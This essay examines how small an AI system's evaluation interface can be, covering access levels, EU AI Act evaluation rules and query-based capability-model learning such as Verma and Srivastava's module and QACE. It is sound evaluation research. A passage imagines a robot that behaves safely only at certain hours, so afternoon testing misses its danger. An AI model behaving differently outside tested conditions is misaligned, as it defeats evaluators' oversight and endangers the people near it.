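# The smallest interface an AI system must expose for independent evaluation

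## What does it mean to evaluate an AI system through its interface alone?

In an independent evaluation of an AI system, a person, organisation or program that did not build the system assesses what it can do, how reliably and how safely. The evaluator often does not know how the system works inside, but does have its interface, which is everything the evaluator can send to the system and observe in return. Srivastava (2021), in *Unifying Principles and Metrics for Safe and Assistive AI*, asked how small that interface can be while still allowing independent evaluation, and how changing it affects the difficulty of the evaluation.

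Someone who watches a household robot fold a shirt cannot tell from the movement alone whether software or a person produced it. The order page for 1X's humanoid robot, *NEO*, promises basic autonomy on arrival and, for complex tasks it does not know, remote supervision by a company employee at scheduled times. The company has not specified which functions will work without human help at launch, according to OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that a person in a VR headset steered the robot throughout one early press trial, in which it took two minutes to fold a single garment and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. Rings of light where the robot's ears would be change colour while a remote operator is connected. A buyer who can see the rings and trusts them can test claims about the software, rather than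 only claims about the robot together with whoever may be helping it.

A regulator facing a closed language model is in a similar position, but has more power to change it. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models and request access to them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires that access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". It can range from an API, through which a program sends requests and receives answers, to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the power to inspect and modify the system's state during use. The regulation leaves the choice of access for a given objective to each individual decision. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests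 for information on 24 August 2026. Such requests can produce useful information about a model, but that is different from being able to query it.

### Srivastava's principles and questions

Srivastava's paper concerns "taskable" systems, which carry out high-level jobs that a user assigns. Examples are a household robot that sets the table and a digital assistant that plans a holiday. He starts from a principle he calls common-sensical, that an AI system must make it easy for its operators (the people who may instruct it) to use it safely. From this he draws four things to measure: how inclusive the set of operators is, how easily they can change the system's behaviour, which tasks the system can do, and what form of safety guarantee comes with it.

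Srivastava points out that the principle ignores the training a person needs to qualify as an operator, so the vendor of an unsafe machine could blame any accident on the operator's training. For systems meant to help large numbers of non-experts, he therefore proposes a stronger principle, that the system must make it easy for its operators to *learn* to use it safely. This adds a fifth measure, the prerequisites and cost of learning. Robot vacuum cleaners can do without it because using them takes almost no skill.

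None of the five measures refers to what is inside the system, but applying them to systems of any design still requires an interface. Srivastava leaves open what the minimal interface is, how the complexity of an evaluation depends on it, and whether researchers can find non-intrusive interface requirements that still support evaluation when operating environments and objectives change. He expects more transparent systems to be easier to evaluate, and he wonders whether capable systems could help by answering general questions. For example, an evaluator need not test a manufacturing robot in every possible situation if the robot can reliably answer "under which situations would you be able to create the proposed assembly?"

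Srivastava's own suggestion is to connect the system to a simulator, give it high-level instructions and observe what it does. Developers already test their systems in simulators, and a taskable system has to accept instructions anyway, so the requirement adds little. He cites early work in which a program chooses the queries itself and uses the responses to build a capability model, a readable description of when each of the system's actions works and what effects it has. His short position paper has no experiments or proofs of its own, and his prediction that the public will favour systems with better interfaces for assessment is a guess.

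### Why leave the design out, and what that costs

Srivastava's main reason for evaluating through the interface is that it allows different designs to be compared. He describes two assistive systems, one that builds profiles of its users and another that plans under partial observability, meaning that it plans without seeing everything that matters. The two need different inputs and have different performance parameters, so a measure made for one suits the other poorly, but both can be assessed on how safely an ordinary person can use them. The research organisation Epoch AI takes this approach to robots. For each task it assesses whichever robot performs best, whether a humanoid, an arm or a drone, and looks at reliability, speed, cost and transfer to new settings. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) goes further and proposes a single behavioural protocol for language models, tool-using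 agents, reinforcement-learning agents and multi-agent systems. The protocol is still a preliminary framework, and whether its scores mean the same thing across such different systems is an empirical question.

Developers also benefit, because they can rebuild a system's internals without invalidating the test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) makes this point about audits that only query a system and examine its outputs. The same audit still works on a new architecture as long as inputs and outputs keep the same form, and the developer exposes fewer trade secrets. This matters more when systems change after sale. 1X, for example, advertises that its robot gains abilities with every software update. Evaluators call such a change in behaviour since the last assessment drift. Drift makes the buyer's old results unreliable, but the buyer can repeat the old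 test on the new version without studying the new design.

An auditor cannot learn everything about a system from its design. Cen and Alur observe that models with the same training data, training procedure or architecture can still differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Auditors have to examine the finished system to see how it behaves, so Cen and Alur treat the ability to query it as the minimum access an auditor should have.

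Cen and Alur concede that tests of behaviour cannot establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that a failed test may not show how to fix the fault. For safety, the bigger limitation is coverage. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast space of possible inputs to a language model, so the results depend on the evaluator's skill at drawing out a capability. Researchers dispute how far this undermines audits without internal access. Still, most AI evaluation has worked without such access, and *AI Evaluation* (2014) already described the field's common practice as task-oriented and mostly black-box.

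### The basic terms

The interface of a robot that delivers parcels inside an office building might consist of the instructions it accepts, a camera feed of its movements and a status message. A **query** is one input or sequence of instructions, such as "take parcel 12 to room 304". The **response** is what the evaluator observes as a result, which could be the route, the time taken and the parcel lying outside room 304. If the evaluator sees only the message "delivered", they cannot check whether the parcel arrived.

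A **simulator** is a program that stands in for the real environment, in this case a virtual building where the robot's software can meet people on the stairs. **Reset** lets the evaluator return the system to a known starting state, with the robot at the depot, its battery full, and no memory of earlier deliveries. Without reset, every query begins in the state where the previous one ended. If the ninth delivery fails, the evaluator cannot easily tell whether the route was too hard or the first eight deliveries had left the robot in a bad state.

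**Black-box access** lets the evaluator see only inputs and outputs, for instance by sending the robot to room 304 and watching it go. **Grey-box access** adds some internal signals, such as the probability that the robot's software assigns to each possible next move. **White-box access** lets the evaluator inspect the internals or run computations on them, for example by examining the weights of the network that detects people to find out why it misses someone in a dark coat. Definitions of these terms vary. Charnock and colleagues list a language model's raw reasoning text under black-box access, although it is an internal signal and so counts as grey-box access under the definition above. Evaluators who report "black-box" results may therefore have had quite different access.

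Evaluation cost has three parts, and an interface that lowers one of them often raises another:

- the number of queries
- the evaluator's own computation and labour
- the burden on the system or its developer of answering

According to Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator with access to a language model's output probabilities can estimate performance directly and with less variance than by sampling answers, which saves queries. The same probabilities can let an outsider work out details of the model's size and architecture, which creates a new security risk for the developer, and safeguards against it take staff time. Srivastava's question to the manufacturing robot also shifts the burden, since it replaces a long series of trials with one query that may be very hard for the robot to answer. The three kinds of burden have no common unit, so calling one interface less demanding than another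 means little without specifying which burden is lower.

### Minimal for which claim?

How much of an interface an evaluator needs depends on the specific question they want to answer. Three claims about the delivery robot illustrate this.

A single observed success shows that a robot can deliver a parcel to the third floor, provided the evaluator can see the parcel arrive and can rule out a hidden human operator. The evaluator needs neither a reset nor a simulator. Failure is harder to interpret, because the robot may be unable to do the task or the evaluator may have phrased the instruction badly. An interface that is enough to confirm an ability can therefore be too little to rule one out. This is a serious limitation when evaluating dangerous capabilities, where the reassuring result is that the system lacks the ability.

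To test the claim that a robot delivers to the third floor at least 95% of the time, the evaluator needs many runs on a fixed version of the software, under conditions that represent normal use. Resetting the system between runs helps keep one from influencing the next. Twenty successful deliveries in a row would not be enough, because a robot with a true success rate of 90% would still achieve that about 12% of the time. A success rate also applies to a particular set of conditions. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, the robotics company Figure reports that a household robot completed 56% of whole tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, without any training on those homes or the objects in them. Figure also says it kept the software fixed for each task. These are sensible precautions, but the results come from the company, have not been independently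 peer reviewed, and cover three chores in one region.

Black-box access may be enough for rates of this kind. Cen and Alur examine New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and find no clear need for stronger access once the auditor knows the distribution of applicants, because the law concerns selection rates. They also note that a statistical test can reject a presumption but cannot confirm one. If the auditor presumes that the robot meets the 95% mark, a small, uninformative sample leaves that presumption standing, so the vendor has an incentive to offer as few runs as possible. If the auditor instead presumes that the robot falls short, the vendor has to supply evidence that it meets the mark.

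A single collision refutes the claim that a robot never drives into a person, but no number of clean runs proves it unless the evaluator adds assumptions. Cen and Alur express such requirements as a limit on the worst loss over a whole set of inputs. An evaluator can estimate the average loss from a sample, but the worst loss may come from an input nobody tried. Even a robot with only twenty commands has about ten trillion possible sequences of ten commands, not counting changes in its surroundings. To establish the claim, the evaluator needs a way to reason about all those cases together, perhaps through white-box access and a proof, or else a physical limit on what the robot can do. Industry often chooses the physical limit. Srivastava notes that AI-powered industrial robots typically work in areas that people cannot enter while the machine is active, except when a person guides it by hand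 within restricted speed and range. The evaluator can then spend most of the effort on checking the barrier and the speed and range limits.

Assumptions matter as much as access here. *AI Evaluation* recommends defining from the start the set of possible systems under evaluation, which it writes as Ω. The reason becomes clear if two robots in Ω would respond identically to every query that the interface allows, while the claim is true of one and false of the other. No amount of querying can then settle the claim. Write R(s) for everything that a system s could show through the interface, and C(s) for whether the claim holds of it. The interface can be sufficient only if, for any two systems s and s′ in Ω,

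R(s) = R(s′) implies C(s) = C(s′).

Suppose one robot stops for people at all hours and another stops for them only until midnight. An evaluator who visits in the afternoon and cannot set the robot's clock will not be able to tell them apart. The evaluator could ask to control the clock, which would enlarge the interface, or could establish by other means that the robot has no access to the time, which would remove the second robot from Ω without changing the interface.

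### Why there may be no single smallest interface

One interface is at least as large as another if an evaluator can use it to reproduce everything the other offers. Some interfaces can be ranked this way. Anyone with a language model's weights can compute its output probabilities, and anyone with those probabilities can generate outputs, so Cen and Alur rank access to weights above access to probabilities, and both above black-box access.

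Many pairs of interfaces cannot be ranked by size. Suppose the developer of the delivery robot offers either a simulator with reset but no internal signals, or the real robot without reset but with a readout of its confidence before each move. The evaluator can stage a thousand near-collisions in the simulator, but needs the readout to see that the real robot was barely confident when it stopped for someone. Neither interface can provide everything the other does, so neither is smaller. An ordering that allows such pairs is called a partial order, and it can have several minimal elements, none of which is smaller than the others.

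Charnock and colleagues treat model access, information about the model and the length of the evaluation as separate dimensions. An evaluator with the weights for one week can do things that an evaluator with black-box access for twenty working days cannot, and vice versa. Charnock and colleagues then propose three access levels that pair deeper model access with fuller information. This simplifies negotiations, but no level combines black-box access with comprehensive documentation, which might work well for evaluating some claims.

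Even a single claim may have several minimal interfaces, each resting on a different assumption, though Srivastava asked about "the minimal external interface" in the singular. The simulator provides good evidence about collisions if it resembles the building, and the confidence readout does if its numbers track real risk. Choosing between them means weighing the work of building a faithful simulator against the developer's reluctance to expose the robot's internal signals.

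## What is the smallest interface that has been shown to suffice?

The early work that Srivastava cites comes from his research group at Arizona State University. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) uses the term "agent-assessment module" for the program that chooses the queries and builds the capability model. The AI system being assessed only has to list its instructions and carry out sequences of them in a simulator. Under some strong assumptions, this is provably enough to recover a complete capability model, though the proof does not show that a smaller interface would fail.

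Verma and colleagues imagine a customer who is unsure whether to trust a robot with her groceries. She could ask a human courier whether they collect orders for several people and whether they carry refrigerated food in an ordinary bag, and she would worry if the courier said yes to both in summer. A robot that only executes commands cannot answer such questions, but she can still learn much of what she needs by having it run commands in a simulator and looking at where the food ends up.

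### What the module needs

The system supplies its instruction set, which lists each command and the objects it takes, for example *load_truck(package, truck, location)*. The user supplies a vocabulary of predicates, which are statements that are true or false in a given situation, such as *at(truck, location)*. Each predicate comes with a definition that a program can check against the state of the simulator. The system does not need access to this vocabulary. The module also needs a compatible simulator.

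A query consists of a starting state and a sequence of instructions. The response gives the number of steps the system completed before one failed, and the state it ended in. Suppose a package and a truck are both at location 1, and the module instructs the system to load the package twice. The system completes one step and ends with the package in the truck. The response does not include why the second load failed, so the module has to infer that the package was no longer at the location.

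The module writes its results in the style of STRIPS, a notation that researchers in automated planning have used since 1971. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold for it to work, and effects, which are the facts it changes. For *load_truck*, the preconditions are that the truck and package are both at the location. The effects are that the package is in the truck and no longer at the location. A user can read this as an "if … then" sentence.

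### How the interrogation works

A predicate can relate to an action in seven ways. The action's precondition may require the predicate to be true, require it to be false, or not mention it. The action's effect may make the predicate true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. That gives nine combinations, but two are redundant, because an action doesn't need to make a predicate true if it already requires it to be true, or false if it requires it to be false. Each pair of action and predicate has these seven options, so two actions and five predicates give 7¹⁰ candidate models, about 280 million.

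The module avoids going through them one byone by filling in the model slot by slot. A slot is one predicate in one action, either among the preconditions or among the effects. The procedure starts from an empty model and runs as follows:

1. The module picks a slot and writes three versions of the model, with the predicate true, false or absent in that slot.
2. It takes two of these versions and computes a query to which they would give different responses.
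3. The system runs the query in the simulator.
4. The module compares the response with what each version predicted and discards a version that the response contradicts.
5. It repeats this for the other pairs of versions, then moves to the next slot.

The module computes the query in step 2 by solving a planning problem. It merges the two versions and gives an ordinary planning program the goal of reaching a disagreement. The versions disagree when only one of them allows the next action, or when they predict different facts after an action. Verma and colleagues prove that this planning problem has a solution exactly when some query of this kind can separate the two versions.

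Discarding a version also discards every complete model that contains it. If ten slots are still open, this can eliminate up to 3¹⁰ complete models, or about 59,000. The number of slots is twice the number of predicates times the number of actions, so it grows far more slowly than the number of candidate models.

Failed runs need more care because a half-finished model lacks the preconditions that the module has not reached yet, and any of these could have caused the failure. The module therefore searches its known states for one that includes everything true at the point of failure, but in which the failed action works. It then varies the facts that differ between the two states, one at a time, to find which ones the action depends on. Because even a failed run settles at least one slot, the interrogation always ends.

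### A driving robot with one action

*Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. A robot has the single action *drive(truck, source, destination)*, and the user's vocabulary covers where a truck is and whether a location is blue. This vocabulary gives four instantiated predicates for the action: the truck is at the source, the truck is at the destination, the source is blue, and the destination is blue. There are 7⁴ = 2,401 candidate models and eight slots.

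Suppose that the truck really does have to be at the source, that driving moves it to the destination, and that colour makes no difference. Location 1 is blue, locations 2 and 3 are not, and the source and destination are always different places. Three well-chosen queries then do nearly all the work:

| Truck starts at | Instruction | Result | Candidate models left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location 1 | Drive from 1 to 2 | Truck arrives at 2 | 36 |
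| Location 3 | Drive from 1 to 2 | Action fails | 18 |
| Location 3 | Drive from 3 to 1 | Truck arrives at 1 | 2 |

The first run rules out most of the candidates because its final state bears on all four predicates. For example, it refutes every model in which the truck must not be at the source, the destination must be blue, or the truck stays where it was. It cannot show whether the truck needed to be at the source or just happened to be there. The second run repeats the instruction with only the truck's position changed, and its failure shows that the position matters. The third run moves the truck from a location that is not blue to one that is, which eliminates the remaining models in which colour matters.

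The two remaining models differ on whether the truck must be absent from the destination before it sets off. No query can settle this, because a truck at the source is never also at the destination. The module keeps both models and treats them as functionally equivalent. This is harmless by the condition in the previous section, because no claim about the robot's behaviour is true under one model and false under the other.

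The module works slot by slot and may need more than three queries to get this far, although it stores responses and reuses them for repeated queries. However many queries it takes, the evaluator needs to control the starting state. If every location in the simulator were blue, the third query would be impossible, and the evaluator could not rule out a model in which the robot can leave only blue locations. A program that only observes past deliveries has the same problem whenever its records contain only blue locations.

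### Tests on planning problems and on images

Verma and colleagues tested the module on ten domains from the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs, and hid each domain's model from it. They also tested it on two simulated games, Sokoban and Doors, which output their state as an image. For these they wrote image classifiers that detect each predicate. The table shows the average number of queries for seven of the competition domains and both games.

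| Domain | Instantiated predicates | Actions | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 5 | 3 | 17 |
| Blocksworld | 9 | 4 | 48 |
| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 68 |
| Termes | 22 | 7 | 134 |
| Rovers | 82 | 9 | 370 |
| Barman | 83 | 17 | 357 |
| Freecell | 100 | 10 | 535 |
| Sokoban (images) | 35 | 3 | 201 |
| Doors (images) | 10 | 2 | 252 |

These are small numbers of queries for such large search spaces. By the seven-options rule, Gripper has about 4.7 trillion candidate models, and the module needed 17 queries. The evaluator's computation took less than 25 milliseconds per query in most domains. Freecell, a card game, took more than two seconds per query, or about 20 minutes in total.

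The module also found the correct model in both image-based games. Doors took more queries than Sokoban even though it has 40 slots and Sokoban has 210, so the number of slots can be a poor predictor of the number of queries.

All of these tests took place in favourable conditions. The competition's hidden models were already written in the kind of notation that the module uses, so the vocabulary was guaranteed to be adequate. The two games came from a framework that supplies a correct planning model for each. The results are good evidence that the interrogation is fast and accurate when its assumptions hold, but they do not measure how often those assumptions hold for a commercial robot.

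### What the correctness theorem assumes

According to the main theorem, the interrogation always terminates, and every model it returns is functionally equivalent to the system's true model. Verma and Srivastava describe the setting as deterministic, fully observable and stationary. The true model must also be expressible in the user's vocabulary.

Determinism means that the same instruction in the same state always has the same result. If the driving robot's wheels slipped once in twenty trips, the module could draw a wrong conclusion about a precondition from that one slip and would not recheck it.

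Full observability means that the evaluator can tell whether each predicate is true in the final state. A parcel that has fallen behind the truck, out of the camera's view, would violate this assumption. In a stationary setting, the rules governing the system and its surroundings don't change while the results are in use. After a software update, the evaluator can restart the interrogation, but this means repeating all the queries.

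An adequate vocabulary has a predicate for every condition that matters. The module also assumes that preconditions are lists in which every item must hold. If a robot drives when *either* the source or the destination is blue, no such list describes this rule, so none of the 2,401 candidates is correct.

When all of this holds, the evaluator has a complete and correct model and does not need to test every possible sequence of instructions. The evaluator can search the model for a sequence of any length that leads to a harmful state. If there is none, the evaluator has established that the robot never reaches such a state. The search takes computation but no further queries. It covers only harms that the vocabulary can describe, and only what follows from instructions. It does not show which instructions the robot would choose if given a goal.

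In some cases, part of the response could be omitted. Suppose the driving robot reported only how many steps it had completed, but not its final state. The evaluator could still learn that a truck had arrived at location 2 by adding an instruction to drive on from there. But if driving also repainted the source, and no action depended on colour, the step count would be the same with or without the repainting. The evaluator therefore needs the full final state to check claims about side effects, but needs it less for claims about which instructions the robot can carry out.

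### Outcomes that involve chance

*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) extends the approach to actions with several possible outcomes, using an algorithm called Query-based Autonomous Capability Estimation (QACE). In the paper's running example, a café robot can try to pick up an item if its arm is empty, its battery has charge, and it is at the item's location. In 70% of attempts it ends up holding the item, in 20% its battery runs out, and in 10% nothing changes.

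The system still has to provide only the names of its capabilities and a way to run them, but the queries take a different form. A fixed sequence of instructions is of little use if the second step depends on how the first one turned out. QACE instead uses policy simulation queries, which specify what the robot should do in each situation it may meet. One such policy for the café robot is:

- if the arm is empty and there is an item on the table, pick it up
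- if the robot is holding an item away from the dishwasher, go to the dishwasher
- if the robot is holding an item at the dishwasher, put it in

The query also sets a starting state, a stopping condition, a maximum number of steps and a number of attempts. The response records every change of state and whether any attempt met the stopping condition. This is more than the deterministic module needs, since it receives only the final state.

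QACE learns in two phases. The first treats each outcome as either possible or impossible and ignores probabilities, because their infinitely many possible values would make the set of candidate models infinite. As before, the algorithm writes versions of the model with a predicate true, false or absent in a slot, and uses a planner to find a policy for which two versions make different predictions. Once it has learned when some capabilities work, it uses them to reach new states in the simulator, which wastes fewer runs than trying instructions at random.

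The second phase estimates the probabilities by counting. If the robot attempts to pick up an item 200 times and ends up holding it 140 times, the estimate is 0.7.

Verma and colleagues prove one result about each of QACE's two phases. The model from the first phase is sound and complete if the evaluator's vocabulary matches the one that describes the system's true model. Sound means that everything the model allows can really happen, and complete means that the model includes everything that can happen. If the evaluator has only some of the necessary predicates, the theorem guarantees soundness but not completeness. Soundness is less useful than completeness to a safety evaluator, because a sound model can still leave out the outcome they are worried about.

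The second result is that the estimated probabilities converge on the true ones as the number of attempts grows without limit, provided that the outcomes are identifiable. An action's outcomes are identifiable if the evaluator can tell them all apart in at least one state. For example, a robot may put a cup of water down cleanly or spill some. These two outcomes look the same on a wet table, so the evaluator needs to be able to start with a dry table.

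Any real evaluation stops after a finite number of attempts. The experiments used five attempts per query and pooled the results across queries. If an action does serious damage once in 100 attempts on average, there is still about a 13% chance that the damage never occurs in 200 attempts, in which case the model would leave it out.

The experiments covered a simulated café robot, a warehouse robot, a driving agent, a first-responder robot and an elevator controller. In each setting, QACE trained on a single problem with at most seven objects and was tested on larger ones. Its predicted probabilities were very close to the true ones in all five. Four of the systems also worked with GLIB, an earlier method that explores by attempting distant goals. On those four, QACE needed at most 4% as many samples as one version of GLIB took to reach its best accuracy. QACE was also faster on three of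 the four.

The exception was the warehouse robot, where GLIB did slightly better. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the robot having just two capabilities, one of them deterministic. However, their appendix lists four capabilities for the warehouse robot and two for the driving agent, so the explanation may apply to the driving agent instead.

The café robot is the most realistic test. The simulator tracks continuous positions and angles for every object, and the robot plans its own arm movements for each instruction. QACE still learned an accurate model using only a few predicates. This is some evidence that the approach can work on a system that does not represent the world in the evaluator's terms.

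### Capabilities that the system does not list

A user may learn very little from an accurate instruction set. For example, a list of the keystrokes that a video-game-playing program accepts does not show whether the program can win. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) distinguishes a system's actions, the basic moves open to it, from its capabilities, which are what it can achieve by planning or learning with those moves. A software update can change a system's capabilities without changing its actions.

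The main example is based on *The Legend of Zelda*. The hero, Link, has to defeat the monster Ganon, collect a key and escape through a door. The evaluator first gives the system random tasks and records the states it passes through. A program then translates these states into the user's vocabulary. The translation omits many small movements because they change pixels but not the truth of any predicate. Each remaining change becomes a candidate capability, and the program merges candidates that differ only in the objects involved.

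The descriptions are still incomplete, so the program completes them with reachability queries. Each query gives the system a starting state and a target state, and the system tries to get from one to the other by its own methods. To find out how Ganon being alive affects whether the system can defeat him, the evaluator can start with Link next to a living Ganon and set a target state that is the same except that Ganon is gone. If the system gets there, the program discards the description in which Ganon must already be dead. From the finished description, the user learns that if Link is next to a living monster, the system can reach a state where the monster is defeated.

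This interface requires less than the original module's in some ways and more in others. The evaluator no longer needs names for the capabilities, and each reachability query returns only success or failure. But the system has to accept arbitrary target states and pursue them by itself, which a robot that only follows commands cannot do. The evaluator also needs recordings of the system at work.

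The guarantees also assume local connectivity, which means that the system can get from any detailed state to any other that looks the same in the user's vocabulary. The Zelda vocabulary has no predicate for the direction Link is facing, although he has to face Ganon to defeat him. This causes no trouble because Link can turn around. The assumption would fail if Link had a sword that broke after one use and the vocabulary had no predicate for whether it was broken. Two states could then look identical to the user even though Link could win from only one.

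If Verma and colleagues' method does not find a capability, that is also weak evidence that the system lacks it. They prove that, as the number of recordings goes to infinity, the method finds every capability the vocabulary can express, provided each capability has some chance of appearing. In a limited set of recordings, a rarely used capability may not appear.

Failed reachability queries have a similar weakness. In tests on four games, systems that followed hand-coded policies almost always needed more queries than systems that searched for a route, because many of the requested routes did not fit the policy. A system may therefore fail a query about a route that it could take but normally doesn't.

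The capability descriptions seem to help people. In an online study, 41 participants received descriptions of the keystrokes and 43 received descriptions of six discovered capabilities. Each then answered five questions about how the system could get from one game state to another. The capability group answered faster and got more questions right. However, the two groups chose from different sets of answers, so some of the gap may be because a plan of a few large steps is easier to pick out than a string of keystrokes.

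### Successors since 2023

Several later projects extend this approach. The workshop paper *Learning AI-System Capabilities under Stochasticity* (Verma, Karia and colleagues, 2023) addresses how to describe capabilities when outcomes involve chance, a case the Zelda work had excluded.

Skysong Innovations' *Independent Audit and Assessment Framework for AI Systems* (2024) describes an "AI Interface Specification" by Srivastava and Verma that is available for licence. The specification sets out which queries a system must accept and what types of output it must return, and a companion tool generates suitable queries. Developers could build to it as a standard, so in form it directly answers Srivastava's question. However, the public description is promotional and contains neither the list of queries nor any test results.

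In *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025) study sequential decision-making by foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as chatbots. They keep the planning-style descriptions but generate test tasks with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves by sampling. As in the earlier work, the test results narrow down the set of possible models of the AI's capabilities.

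Language models make the original assumptions harder to satisfy. A delivery robot has a fixed list of commands, but a language model accepts any text. Two instructions that mean the same to a person may also produce different behaviour. Before testing, the evaluator has to decide which differences in wording to ignore in order to define something like an instruction set.

### Who builds the simulator, and who picks the vocabulary?

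Verma and colleagues call their interface rudimentary, and it does require little of the AI system. But the evaluator can learn little from the list of instructions unless someone also provides a simulator that can start in many different states and report what happened, a set of predicates, and code that checks each predicate.

Developers are the obvious people to provide the simulator, since they already test their systems in one. Verma and colleagues argue that giving evaluators access to it would support regulation while letting developers keep their internal software private. This is reasonable, but the learned model then describes the system as it behaves in the simulator. If a developer's virtual office has no wet floors, the evaluator will learn nothing about how the delivery robot handles them. The ethics statement in *Asking the Right Questions* acknowledges that errors in a simulator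 carry over to the results, and leaves the problem to separate research on verifying simulators.

An evaluator who builds the simulator can include the wet floors, but must also supply the robot's software with realistic camera images and sensor readings, which takes a lot of work and some knowledge of the design. A simulator shared by a whole industry would spread this work, but only across robots that do similar jobs with similar sensors. In low-risk settings the evaluator can use the real robot instead, though Verma and colleagues do not settle when that would be safe.

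The vocabulary raises similar problems, because even a simple predicate can be defined badly. Verma and colleagues give the example of defining block *a* as "on" block *b* when they have the same horizontal position and *a* is higher. By this definition, *a* is on *b* even if another block is between them or *a* is hanging in mid-air. In the café experiment, the predicate definitions came from the robot's own planning system. That is convenient for research, but an independent evaluator who did the same would be relying on the system's own definition of what counts as holding a cup or having charge.

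A missing predicate can do more damage than an imprecise one. The robot from the previous section stops for people only until midnight. If the simulator runs at random times of day and the vocabulary has no predicate for time, QACE would treat the difference in behavior before and after midnight as chance, because it assumes that the vocabulary is adequate. If a quarter of the runs took place after midnight, it would report that the robot stops for people about 75% of the time. A buyer would conclude that the robot is unreliable at all hours, when it is dangerous only after midnight.

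Adding a predicate takes fairly few extra queries. One more instantiated predicate would raise the driving robot's candidate models from 2,401 to 16,807, but its slots only from eight to ten. Knowing which predicates to add and writing definitions that work is harder. A predicate such as "there is a person on the route" is useful only if the simulator contains people who move realistically, and the evaluator can define it only if they can see where those people are in the simulator. An evaluator who wants to choose their own vocabulary must therefore be able to read the simulator's state, and a developer who hides part of that state limits which harms the evaluator can describe.

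## How does the kind of question a system can answer change the cost?

The module that Verma and colleagues built uses only queries about what happens when the system carries out given instructions from a given starting state. Some evaluators have less to work with, such as a log of past deliveries. Others may get more, such as an explanation of why an instruction failed or a description of when the system could complete a whole task. Richer answers reduce the number of queries needed, but they can be harder for the system to produce, and the evaluator has to decide whether to believe them.

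### Watching without asking

A log of past deliveries can make a coincidence look like a cause. Verma and Srivastava give the example of a robot that has only ever delivered blue crates. Another year of such logs would not show whether colour matters, but an evaluator who can set the starting state can find out by running the robot once with a red crate.

FAMA, a passive learner that Aineto, Jiménez and Onaindia published in 2019, shows how the mistake gets into a model. It turns explaining the observed runs into a planning problem, then adds to each action's preconditions every fact that was true every time the action took place. If every observed drive started at a blue location, "the source is blue" becomes a precondition of driving. Some passive learners guard against this by deleting any precondition that no action can change, such as the colour of a building. Verma and Srivastava point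 out that this fails if the robot can also paint locations, because an action can then change their colour.

Logs can also hide real preconditions. If every recorded drive stays within one city, the evaluator cannot tell whether the robot can drive to another. Logs that record only successful actions are especially poor evidence, since it often takes a failure to show that a condition was necessary.

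Verma and Srivastava compared FAMA with their own active module. They gave FAMA random runs of three actions each, the length of the module's longest queries, and kept adding runs until it ran out of memory. The module took less time per query and converged better on the correct model. FAMA sometimes came close to the correct model sooner, but its accuracy kept fluctuating as they added runs. In practice, an evaluator has no correct model to compare with and so cannot tell when to stop. FAMA also ran out of memory on two of the ten planning domains, set up a faulty planning problem on a third, and could not learn the correct model of Termes, where some actions require a fact to be false.

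The comparison somewhat favours the module because the test did not use FAMA's ability to work with incomplete records, and random runs of three actions may be less informative than a well-chosen log. The two programs also differ in ways other than whether they can choose their queries, so the test does not isolate the benefit of choosing.

### When the evaluator is a language model

A more controlled test comes from Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to work out the rules of three types of hidden system:

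- short programs that turn a list of numbers into a single number
- artificial languages whose rules determine which strings of letters are allowed
- an equation from economics that says which of two baskets of goods is worth more

GPT-4o received either up to 100 random examples of the system's behaviour, or ten examples followed by up to 50 queries of its own. With random examples alone, it stopped improving after about ten. Statistical programs that applied Bayesian inference to the examples kept improving, so the later examples contained useful information that GPT-4o failed to extract. When it could choose its own queries, its results improved steadily on all three types of system.

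To find out why, Geng and colleagues gave GPT-4o the record of those queries and responses as ready-made data. It did worse than when it had chosen the queries itself. Llama-3.3-70B gained little from GPT-4o's queries and did better with its own. The Bayesian programs did not consistently benefit from GPT-4o's queries either. This suggests that the queries were useful mainly because they tested GPT-4o's hypotheses at the time. However, GPT-4o could not write out its analysis between queries when it received the ready-made data. This may explain part of the difference, because such analysis raised its score on the artificial languages from 24.1 to 34.7 in a separate test.

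An auditor who relies on a language model to interpret results may therefore learn less from another auditor's test log than from querying the system directly. The interrogation module would reach the same conclusions from a log that contained the same queries, because its conclusions depend only on the responses. Geng and colleagues used noise-free hidden systems, and newer models may learn more from passive data than GPT-4o did.

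### Asking what happens, and asking why

Verma and Srivastava call the module's usual question a "plan outcome query". They put the evaluator's work, in the worst case, as growing no faster than in proportion to the number of predicates times the number of actions. The measured results are consistent with this. In the ten planning domains, the module needed between 0.25 and 1.3 queries for each pair of instantiated predicate and action. In Doors, one of the image-based games, it needed 12.6.

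They also introduce the "action precondition query", which additionally asks why a step failed. Suppose the evaluator instructs a delivery robot to load a parcel when its truck is somewhere else. A plan outcome query reveals only that the robot completed zero steps. An action precondition query also reveals that the step failed because the truck and the parcel must both be at the loading bay.

Verma and Srivastava argue that with this richer response, two queries per action are enough. The evaluator first tries the action in a state where it is bound to fail, to learn its preconditions, and then in a state where it works, to learn its effects. The number of queries therefore grows in proportion to the number of actions, and adding predicates no longer increases it.

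| Domain | Predicates × actions | Plan outcome queries (measured) | Action precondition queries (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 15 | 17 | 6 |
| Logistics | 108 | 68 | 12 |
| Rovers | 738 | 370 | 18 |
| Freecell | 1,000 | 535 | 20 |

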